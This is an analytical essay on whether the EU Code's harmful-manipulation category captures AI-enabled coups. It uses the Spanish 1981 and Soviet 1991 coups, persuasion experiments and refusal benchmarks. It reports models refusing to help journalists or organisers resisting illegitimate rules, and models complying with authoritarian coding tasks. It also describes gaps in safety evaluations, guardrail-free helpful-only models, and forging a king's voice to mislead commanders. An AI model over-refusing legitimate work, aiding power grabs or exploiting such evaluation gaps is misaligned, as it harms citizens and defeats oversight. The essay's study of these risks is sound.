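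The results don't measure whether AI could talk an officer into joining a coup. An officer would risk prison or death, and could rely on training and consult colleagues and the chain of command. The researchers also found that effects varied by subject and country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. If results for supplements don't predict results for investments, results for policy opinions are probably weak evidence about obedience to orders. Researchers also can't test this directly, because no review board would let them try to turn real soldiers against their government. King writes that the company is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, and that it will study audio, video, images and agents next.

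### How Gemini 3 Pro scored

Google had already used a smaller version of this experiment to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 421 chatted with a model with instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and the other 189 read cards instead.

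Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Google bases its decision mainly on effectiveness because its threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level and wasn't close to the lower "alert threshold", which is meant as a warning that a model may soon reach that level.

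Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. That is useful evidence about what the model refuses to write for a malicious user, but many requests a coup would involve, such as for a duty roster or a list of bridges, don't look harmful on their own.

Google names "democratic degradation" as a possible harm from persuasive AI, but its risk modelling concentrated on the areas its own experts considered least remote. The test that decided the result measured opinions, petitions and donations.

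### A model that can't persuade but can plan

A model might be no more persuasive than a page of search results, yet plan complicated operations better than any general's staff and direct thousands of drones and cameras at once. A government that had such a model to itself would need far fewer people to take and hold power.

Under Google's procedure, some volunteers would chat with the model about public policy while others read the cards. Since the model persuades no better than the cards, its odds ratios would be close to 1. Those are lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, so the model would look safer than Gemini 3 Pro on manipulation and would reach neither the alert threshold nor the manipulation level.

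It would therefore need no safeguards under this heading. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, only for a model that reaches a critical level. It also requires the measures it lists against misuse, such as monitoring, identity checks and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, only at that level. If the model reached none of Google's other levels either, Google would treat its risk as acceptable for both further development and release under the framework.

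Google justifies this rule by saying that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe risk scenarios. But that follows only if the company's scenarios include every serious danger. None of Google's levels directly measures how well a model plans a seizure of power or commands armed machines. Google says it keeps looking for further risks, so it could add a level that does.

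A model this capable might well reach one of the other levels. If it could automate AI research, for example, Google would recommend much stronger protection against theft. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions "concentration of economic power" among the dangers of automated research. But protection against theft does not stop a lawful customer, such as a defence ministry, from using the model as its leaders wish.

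The example is extreme, since a model that understands people well enough to plan a coup would probably be persuasive too. But the problem would remain even if the model were persuasive. Google would then apply safeguards against manipulation, and these could stop the model from writing deceptive messages to officers without stopping it from planning troop movements.

The test can also miss manipulation itself. A model could tell five plotters which officers are wavering, whom each officer trusts and which false rumour would sway him, and the plotters could then spread the rumours in person. The Code's word "enabling" arguably covers this, but the model's score in the chat experiment would stay the same because the officers never talk to the model.

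A better test would give one team the model and another team only ordinary tools, and measure how well each misleads volunteers playing the officers. Developers already use this design for biological risks. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it took into account a laboratory trial that compared novices who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. A similar trial for manipulation would cover the plotters' use of rumours, but still not their use of drones.

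## Which parts of a power seizure does the category catch?

On one influential account, what officers believe about each other matters more in a coup than how many tanks the plotters have. Spreading false rumours among officers may therefore be the most important part of a coup. If that account is right, the harmful-manipulation category covers a large part of the risk of AI-enabled coups, even though its text never mentions them.

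### Officers back the side they expect to win

Most of the Ghanaian officers whom the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed for *Seizing power* said their politics had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side that seemed likelier to win. Singh also drew on interviews with other coup participants, 300 hours in all, and built a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejects two older views, which Orbach (2017) summarises in a review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*: that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and that it is an election among officers, who support whoever they agree with.

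Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Suppose a colonel prefers the government to the plotters. Backing the government is worth 10 to him if it wins, backing the coup is worth 6 if it succeeds, and backing the losing side is worth 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, backing it is worth 6*p* on average and backing the government is worth 10(1 − *p*). He joins the coup once *p* is above 10/16, or 62.5%. Plotters who raise his estimate from 50% to 70% gain his battalion without changing his opinion of the government.

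The other officers are making the same calculation, so a false belief that the coup has won can cause it to win. Another review, in Australian Outlook, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", in which the plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already defected. The traditional method is to seize the main broadcaster and announce victory. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh explained that a broadcast works better than many private messages because it creates common knowledge, meaning that each officer hears the claim and knows the others have heard it.

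The same method can defeat a coup. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, on Singh's account. Yeltsin's supporters spread misinformation that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament. (The Code's definition doesn't ask whose cause is just, so a model that helped with Yeltsin's campaign could meet the four conditions too.)

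Critics accept that expectations matter but doubt that they matter as much as Singh claims. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that his data leave out coups before 1950. The conspirators in the July 1944 plot against Hitler kept assuring other officers that the whole army was with them. Once it became clear that Hitler was alive, few believed them, because everyone assumed that soldiers loyal to him wouldn't follow anyone else. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

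Turkey's failed coup of 2016 also fits the theory poorly. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz notes that the rebels took over the state broadcaster, a news channel and a newspaper, and still lost. She suggests that loyalty and legitimacy may come first, because plotters whom the army regards as illegitimate will struggle to make any message believable. Singh responds that the rebels shut the news channel down too late, after President Erdoğan had used it to reach the public, and that they had a newscaster read an anonymous statement when a general should have shown his face.

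These objections mean that plotters could win fewer coups with a good bluff. But if officers obey an emperor or a president more readily than they follow the crowd, a plotter can also try to imitate that leader's voice.

### Spain, 23 February 1981

In 1981, Spain had been a democracy for only a few years, and parts of its army resented the change. The coup plotters had different aims, but they all relied on the false claim that King Juan Carlos supported them. *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain* (Powell, 2019) describes how General Alfonso Armada, who used to run the royal household, won over General Jaime Milans del Bosch, the army's commander in the Valencia region. Armada led Milans, a devout monarchist, to believe that the king wanted urgent action to replace the prime minister. The claim was plausible because Armada often spoke to the king.

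At 6:23 pm on 23 February, Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero arrived at parliament with about 320 civil guards, members of Spain's militarised police. Around half of them burst into the chamber and took the government and all 350 deputies hostage, while Tejero shouted "in the name of the King". At 6:45 pm Milans declared a state of emergency in Valencia and sent tanks onto the streets. He said he would keep order until he received instructions from the king.

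The army's best-equipped division, stationed near Madrid, was preparing to advance on the capital. Its commander, General Juste, had heard that the king supported the uprising but grew suspicious. He telephoned the palace and asked for Armada, whom he expected to find there. Someone at the palace told him that Armada wasn't there and wasn't expected. The units preparing to advance soon stood down.

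The king spent the evening phoning the captains general, who commanded Spain's military regions. According to Powell, they offered him their obedience once he told them he opposed the coup. An unsigned file described in Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* says that at 10:35 pm he also sent them all written instructions to maintain the constitutional order. His recorded address to the nation went out only at 1:15 am because rebel troops had occupied the television headquarters until after 9 pm.

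The king's broadcast probably helped by telling every officer at once what he had already told the commanders in private. Singh told On the Media that the king defeated the coup with it, but Powell's timeline suggests that it mattered less. By 1:15 am the division near Madrid had been standing down for hours and most of the commanders had already heard from the king. Armada and Tejero had also quarrelled inside parliament after Tejero refused to let Armada offer the deputies a coalition government, and Powell thinks this doomed the coup. The broadcast also didn't settle everything, because at 4 am the king was still telling Milans that "this must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*.

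Spain declassified 153 documents on the coup in February 2026, but they include no transcripts of the king's calls with the captains general (Ara, *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup*, 2026). The documents can't confirm the king's written claim that half of the eleven favoured joining the coup but wouldn't act against him.

Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain-general of Madrid, later explained that the king had ordered him to stop the coup. "If he had ordered me to assault the Cortes, I would have done so," he said, referring to parliament. His account doesn't fully fit Singh's theory, since he was following the king and not the likely winner. But it shows how much depended on what officers believed the king wanted, and the plotters tried to control that belief with little more than Armada's reputation and shouting.

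### A forged call from the king

If the plotters of 1981 had had a model that could imitate the king's voice and hold a conversation, it could have telephoned every captain-general while Tejero's men were entering parliament and ordered him to support the uprising. The plotters could also have used a model to write a different message to each commander, such as a hint to a monarchist that the palace approved, or a list for a cautious man of colleagues who had supposedly joined already.

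| Condition | Forged call | Tailored messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | The plotters want commanders to follow an order the king never gave | The plotters want each commander to think that the coup is winning |
| Of human behaviour or beliefs | A commander sends out his tanks | A commander raises his estimate of the coup's chances |
| In a large population or high-stakes decision-makers | Eleven men command the regions' troops | The same eleven men |
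| By persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Deception | Deception and personalised targeting |

Both plans clearly meet all four conditions. The forged call also fits the Code's emphasis on conversations over several turns and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. It would "significantly enhance" what the plotters could do, compared with almost any baseline. In 1981 they needed a general who knew the king personally, and he could speak to only one person at a time.

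The strongest argument for the category is that it covers the lie the whole plot depended on, even though that lie had only eleven targets. A company that took the definition seriously would have to ask whether its model can impersonate a head of state to a military commander, and what would stop a user from trying.

The forged call might still fail. Juste discovered the truth by ringing the palace himself, and a commander today could do the same or ask the caller something only the king would know. Tailored messages have a further weakness, because each officer also needs to believe that the others are convinced, and commanders who compare their messages may find contradictions.

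Plotters can also use forgeries to cast doubt on the defenders' messages. Orbach expects that in future coups neither side will be able to silence the other, so each will try to make the other's news look fake. Plotters with good forgeries could release several false royal addresses before the real one, and officers might then wait to see which was genuine. Every hour of waiting would have helped Tejero's side. The Code's definition covers this use too, because the forgeries aim to distort what officers believe.

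### Elections as a route to power

A would-be autocrat may be able to start without military support by winning an election, then using the office to weaken the courts, parliament and press that could remove him.

Suppose a candidate uses a model to invent scandals about a rival and discuss them with millions of voters. He wins, and three years later he dismisses the constitutional court by decree. The category covers the campaign, because it deceives a large population for a purpose, but not the decree, which manipulates nobody. If he had won with an honest campaign and then issued the same decree, the category would cover nothing he did.

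This also makes the risk easy to underestimate. A company might describe the deceptive campaign in a scenario but measure the harm by how many voters the campaign misled or whether it changed the result. The much greater harm comes later, when voters can no longer remove the winner. A scenario that ends on election night would leave out that harm but could still formally fulfil the duty.

The category applies again if the leader uses AI to stay in power by deceiving the public, for example before a referendum on abolishing term limits. How dangerous this is depends on how many people AI can persuade, how long the effect lasts, and whether people will listen to AI at all.

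### How AI compares with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders who had strong reasons to try. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human arguing for the position, and weren't told which it was. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

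The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many returned for another round after eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

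| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

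The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect.

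Like Google DeepMind's experiments, these count honest persuasion as well as trickery, so the 13 points don't measure harmful manipulation. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. This suggests that a campaign could use the same method with invented facts and lose little of the effect, at least until somebody corrected them.

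The findings apply less to the king's captains general. A commander on the telephone hears speech at human speed, so AI would lose much of the advantage it had in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion by strangers, and note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The forged call exploits that familiarity. AI made an average of 37 factual claims in the study's conversations, but a commander who thinks he is talking to the king doesn't need that many to be persuaded.

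### Why large effects in experiments may not win elections

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment also received a new £1 to give or keep. About four and a half months after their conversation, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

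So a single conversation in spring would probably do little to help a candidate in an autumn election. A conversation in the last week of the campaign could matter more, because the effect wouldn't have time to fade. The study also didn't test the effect of having such conversations every week.

A campaign must also get voters to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, but real voters can leave the chat. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in their estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with 10,417 people in total, participants chatted with a version of Claude about a political issue, watched a video made by people, or saw an unrelated video. In one experiment, Claude argued for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In the other, it argued about tuition,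 transgender people's use of restrooms or the minimum wage.

In the tuition experiment, the chatbot moved people about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher did (0.363 and 0.349 points on a five-point scale). Five weeks later, both effects had shrunk to about 0.2 points. In the other experiment, the chatbot also did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues then estimated that, once a campaign has paid for a voter's attention, persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Persuading 100,000 voters would therefore cost $4.8–7.4 million with a chatbot and $10 million without one. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but a rival could match it by raising a few million dollars more. They also found traditional methods much easier to scale up. They concluded that chatbots probably weren't a substantial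 persuasion threat to democratic societies at the time, though they expected the risk to grow.

Their models are now old, and newer ones do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two further survey experiments in which seven more recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Advertisements are also a weak standard of comparison. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found in 59 randomised experiments that political advertising has small effects regardless of sender or audience.

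Tailoring messages to the recipient may add less than people fear. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. If that holds more widely, "personalised targeting" is the least worrying of the Code's three means for swaying mass opinion. It could still matter a great deal with commanders, because a plotter who knows which colleague an officer trusts can fake a message from that colleague.

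Given these studies, it is unlikely that a party could take over a mature democracy just by buying access to a persuasive chatbot. But a chatbot could change the result of a very close election. If a campaign got 2% of voters to talk to one and a tenth of them switched from the rival, the campaign's lead would grow by 0.4 percentage points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The opposing side may well be doing the same, though.

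The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have the same trouble reaching voters, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer's leaders could go further and slant the model's answers before an election. This would meet the four conditions if it misled voters.

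### The complaint that election risks are too vague

The European Partnership for Democracy wants the Code to deal with elections much more explicitly, with named threats and a separate category. This is partly because it believes the rest of the AI Act protects elections poorly. The Act classes an election-related AI system as high-risk only if someone intends it to influence a result or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that organises a campaign. The organisation argues that intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses, so tools for targeting voters or making deepfakes could escape the high-risk rules.

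It also recommends safeguards, including watermarks on AI-generated political content, limits on deepfakes and heavy personalisation around elections, and detection tools for election authorities.

The drafters could add a list of named threats introduced by the word "including", which would set a minimum without narrowing the definition. A company would then have to examine, say, a week of false calls telling voters that polling stations have closed. The list itself would date quickly. One written in 2025 might have included synthetic voice calls and left out whatever campaigns use in 2029, but the definition could still cover the newer methods.

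However, more detail about elections would do little to prevent coups. The organisation's proposed safeguards mainly protect voters, public debate and confidence in the count. For example, a watermark designed for political advertisements wouldn't help a captain-general recognise a faked phone call from the king unless his telephone could check for it.

### What the category would miss in the Spanish plot

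Suppose the plotters of 1981 had used AI at every stage. The category would apply to some of their steps and not to others.

| Step in the plot | Would the category cover AI's help? |
|---|---|
| Armada misleads Milans about the king's wishes | Yes, it deceives a senior commander |
| The plotters divide the work between Madrid and Valencia | No, this coordinates people who already agree |
| Tejero's men hold the deputies at gunpoint | No, this is force |
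| Tejero claims to act in the king's name | Yes, if the claim is meant to deceive deputies or officers |
| Troops occupy the television headquarters | Probably not, since they keep the truth from people by force |
| Milans puts tanks on the streets of Valencia | No, although a lie persuaded him to do it |

Safeguards against manipulation could nevertheless have disrupted this plot if the plotters had depended on AI for their lies. Milans might never have joined if he hadn't believed that the king approved, and Tejero alone had no realistic chance of governing Spain. Blocking one step can therefore prevent harm from steps that the category doesn't cover.

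That only works when the plotters need the lie and can't tell it convincingly without AI. Armada deceived Milans in person. Other plotters may not need the lie because enough officers already want the government gone.

The order may also be real. Powell observes that the king could easily have made the coup succeed if he had wanted to, because the commanders were ready to obey him. If he had telephoned Quintana Lacaci and told him to storm parliament, Quintana would have known who was calling and what he was being asked to do, and by his own account he would have done it. A model that refused to imitate the king's voice would have made no difference.

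## Does the category cover a model that helps to plan a coup?

The Spanish plotters of 1981 had tanks, hostages and a convincing lie, but Armada and Tejero quarrelled during the coup over its purpose. A competent adviser might have spotted the problem weeks earlier. Such advice does not require a forged voice or a false report, so a rule about manipulation probably would not cover it.

### What a strategic adviser could contribute

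Much of the planning that Forethought worries about consists of judgements about people. If officers back the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a plotter needs to know what each faction expects and when those expectations might shift. Plotters have usually had to rely on gossip. A model given a decade of speeches, promotion records and newspaper reports might provide better estimates, though it would miss anything nobody had written down.

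A sitting president may care more about the law than about the army. Forethought expects advanced AI to help such leaders find weak points in constitutional safeguards. For example, a constitution might let parliament end a state of emergency but set no deadline for the vote. A good constitutional lawyer could find that gap, but a model could compare every statute, court rule and parliamentary procedure in the country and work out which gaps matter in combination.

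AI could also reduce the number of people who have to know about the plan. Suppose each confidant has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 40 confidants, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. With five, it is about 23%. The 5% is invented, and real confidants aren't independent, since one arrest can frighten the rest into talking, but having fewer confidants still lowers the risk of exposure. Forethought makes the same point about secret weapons research, which AI could carry out without human workers who might blow the whistle.

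Even with good advice, however, a plotter still needs soldiers or machines to surround the parliament. A merely decent adviser also helps a plotter much less than the better-than-human strategist that Forethought has in mind.

### When only the plotter has the model

Exclusive access to a model makes its help with planning a coup much more dangerous, because the value of strategic advice depends on what the other side knows. If only the president's office has the model, opposition lawyers and the constitutional court's staff may not learn about the gap in the emergency law until the president issues the decree. With the same model, they can find the gap too and press parliament to close it.

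Forethought describes several ways a few people could gain sole use of the most advanced AI. Only a few organisations build such systems, and rising costs or a government takeover of development could reduce that number. A company whose AI can do AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. A few people within that company or a government could then demand sole use of the best systems on grounds of security or productivity.

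Unequal access already exists in a mild form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. The public can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. This restriction is a sensible precaution and gives the vetted users no obvious advantage in political strategy. But a future company could use the same safety argument to justify keeping the model that is best at political strategy for itself.

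Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small circle has them alone. Sharing would also help some plotters, but an outsider with a brilliant plan would still lack troops and legal authority. Courts and parliaments already have powers that they could use better with the same advice. The case for sharing therefore seems stronger for strategy than for capabilities such as weapons design.

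### Accurate advice and the four conditions

Suppose a president asks a model which court would be slowest to rule on a decree postponing an election, and the model answers correctly. The president is a high-stakes decision-maker, so the example meets the category's condition on targets. But the model hasn't distorted his beliefs, because he now understands the courts better. It hasn't used persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on him either. The example therefore fails the first and last conditions, and failing either one puts it outside the category.

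The category covers some models that give dishonest advice. If someone built a model to push a hesitant general into a coup by exaggerating his chances, it would meet all four conditions. If the model exaggerates only because it tends to flatter its users, nobody is pursuing an aim, and the distortion is arguably not "strategic". The category does not cover a model that gives honest advice, which is more useful to a plotter.

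### Plans that contain a lie

One could object that the category would cover most coup plans, because nearly all of them include some deception. The Code's word "enabling" applies to what people do with a model's output, so a model that writes a plan with a cover story helps to deceive whoever hears the story.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. xAI's model Grok complied with a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". The appearance of modernisation is meant to deceive the public, and perhaps members of parliament, so that part of the request meets the four conditions. But a government with a large enough majority could pass the same reform openly. The judges would lose their independence either way, but the category would cover only the deception.

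Plotters hide their plans, but that secrecy doesn't support the objection. The Code defines deception as producing false beliefs, and keeping quiet mostly leaves people uninformed. A false explanation for troop movements would count as deception, but saying nothing about them probably wouldn't.

A better version of the objection is that planning skill makes a model better at deception, so companies should measure it as part of manipulation. Anthropic did something like this for its September 2026 models when it tested how well an AI agent could run an influence campaign by itself. A version without safeguards scored in the range associated with Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models.

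So planning can count under the category when the plan is to manipulate someone. But safeguards based on such a test would be designed to detect influence campaigns rather than other coup planning, such as asking which court is slowest.

### Rules on what a model may help with

Developers address this kind of help mainly in documents that describe how their models should behave. In 2025, Forethought recommended that these documents and government contracts include rules against assisting coups.

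*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. In a passage quoted in the law-review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic writes that Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution also counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes if a group of people, including Anthropic's own employees, uses AI "to illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power".

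Anthropic compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison fits Forethought's argument well, because a model that follows the rule can refuse to take part, as people can. The rule also covers the honest adviser, because it applies even when no one is deceived.

OpenAI's rules are less direct. Its *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) contains "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises the company's position as a rule that its models should not erode civic participation. Cancelling an election plainly erodes civic participation, but advice on which general resents which colleague does so only remotely, although a model could still refuse to give it for other reasons.

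OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't train models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, since a plotter who wants to exploit the gaps in an emergency law could ask for them in the same words as a parliamentary committee that wants to close them. Hall makes a similar point about officials who ask for help with content moderation, since the model often can't see enough of the context to tell public administration from repression.

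Even a strict rule of this kind differs from a risk that a company must assess under the Code:

| | Harmful manipulation under the Code | A company's rule against aiding power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How capable the model is, in tiers | Whether the model refuses, if the company chooses to test this |
| Threshold | Tiers help decide whether the risk is acceptable | None |
| Scenarios | The company must write them | None required |
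| Regulator | The company reports to the AI Office | No report required |

The rule also has the advantage of applying to every request from the first day, while a risk assessment can end with the company accepting the risk and adding no safeguards. But the company can rewrite its rule at any time. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for shaping the model and not a source of legal liability.

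### How often models refuse

In March 2026, Hall tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. He wrote 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to coding tasks inside software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct authoritarian request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a "social credit" database without questioning the database's purpose. Someone planning a coup can similarly give a model a series of small tasks that each look harmless. Hall's percentages cover authoritarian requests in general, so they aren't refusal rates for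 coup planning. He also hadn't yet checked the AI scores against human ratings.

Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on more ordinary requests for help gaining power. The requests named no method, so a model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the method was violent or illegal. An AI judge counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no significant help.

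| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| A control request that shifts no power but that models often refuse | 20.3% |

When the user wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 13.8% of requests if the target was an individual and 41.3% if it was a whole society. Refusals of the control requests showed no such rise, which suggests that the models respond to how many people would lose power. Still, they gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. The settings included fiction, business and academia, so not all of these requests were serious political plots. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the rates.

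Martorell and colleagues found that whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant had little effect on refusals. They detected no effect within any one type of request, and only a modest rise in refusals for more powerful users when they combined the types. This matters for self-coups, where the person asking is already in charge.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which covers planning coups and self-coups, election tampering and political surveillance. An AI investigator tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model in simulated situations, and an AI judge scores the result. Anthropic averages the scores over about 2,600 investigations on all sorts of subjects, so we can't tell from a low score how often the model refuses to plan a coup. The measure is in the part of the report on the model's general behaviour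 and has no tier like the one for manipulation.

Hall, whose test inspired the measure, writes in his newsletter Free Systems that Opus 4.8 improved on earlier models. But he thinks the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. At an AI company, this needn't be hard. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A plotter with access to one wouldn't have any guardrails to get around.

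An official can also claim authority. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A president planning a self-coup could often make such a claim truthfully, at least until the coup began.

Models may refuse to help people resisting a coup more often than they refuse the plotters. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help users get around rules even when an illegitimate authority has imposed them. A journalist who asks how to keep publishing under a junta's censorship order could therefore be refused help.

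Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models, partly with requests adapted from Hall's test, including a set on military coups. In a separate experiment, they asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful politics and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

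Citizens who want to stop a coup usually have to organise strikes and marches. If the plotters have a model without safeguards and the public has one that refuses to help with a march, the refusals add to the plotters' advantage.

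## Does it cover AI that replaces soldiers, police and officials?

Whether a march or a strike stops a coup often depends on whether soldiers, police officers and clerks obey the new rulers. AI that does their jobs might never refuse orders. The harmful-manipulation category fits this danger poorly, because a leader whose machines obey doesn't need to manipulate anyone.

### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

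A president who orders the arrest of the opposition needs people to draw up a list of names, find the addresses, drive the vans and guard the cells. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth traces the idea that rulers rely on such "pillars of support" to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action.

Soldiers, police and officials often refuse orders without openly rebelling. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts both desertion and "shirking" as defection. Security forces shirk when they stand by instead of carrying out orders to repress. A police unit can deliberately arrive late, or a clerk can deliberately lose a file. Such acts are hard to punish because they look like incompetence.

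The mere possibility of refusal also restrains rulers. A general who suspects that his troops won't fire on a crowd may never give the order, so historians have no refusal to record.

But refusal is not reliable protection. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership jailed him and found other commanders, and the army cleared the city, killing hundreds of people at least.

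### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, a committee of eight senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, announced that it had taken power. The committee was holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. Tanks drove into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia (then a Soviet republic), stayed in the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it.

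The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August. Alpha, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, was supposed to lead the assault, with help from airborne and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers looked at the building and the crowd and told their commander they wouldn't take part. Other commanders stalled. Three young men died that night in a confrontation with armoured vehicles near the parliament, but the assault never happened. Later that day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

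It is hard to know exactly why the officers refused, because most accounts come from participants, who had reason to stress their own courage once Yeltsin had won. Conscience can't be the whole explanation, because in January that year Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, where Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians. Gorbachev denied ordering that attack, so the officers had good reason to fear being blamed for another. An officer who believed the rumours of mass desertion that Yeltsin's supporters were spreading would also have expected the coup to fail.

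All of these motives stopped the assault because the plotters needed people to carry it out. If they had instead commanded armed drones and robots that obeyed the defence minister, neither the prospect of a trial nor a rumour of desertion would have deterred the machines. The plotters could still have lost their nerve, and several of them seem to have been reluctant to cause a massacre, but that reluctance would have been the main obstacle left.

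### What research says about defection

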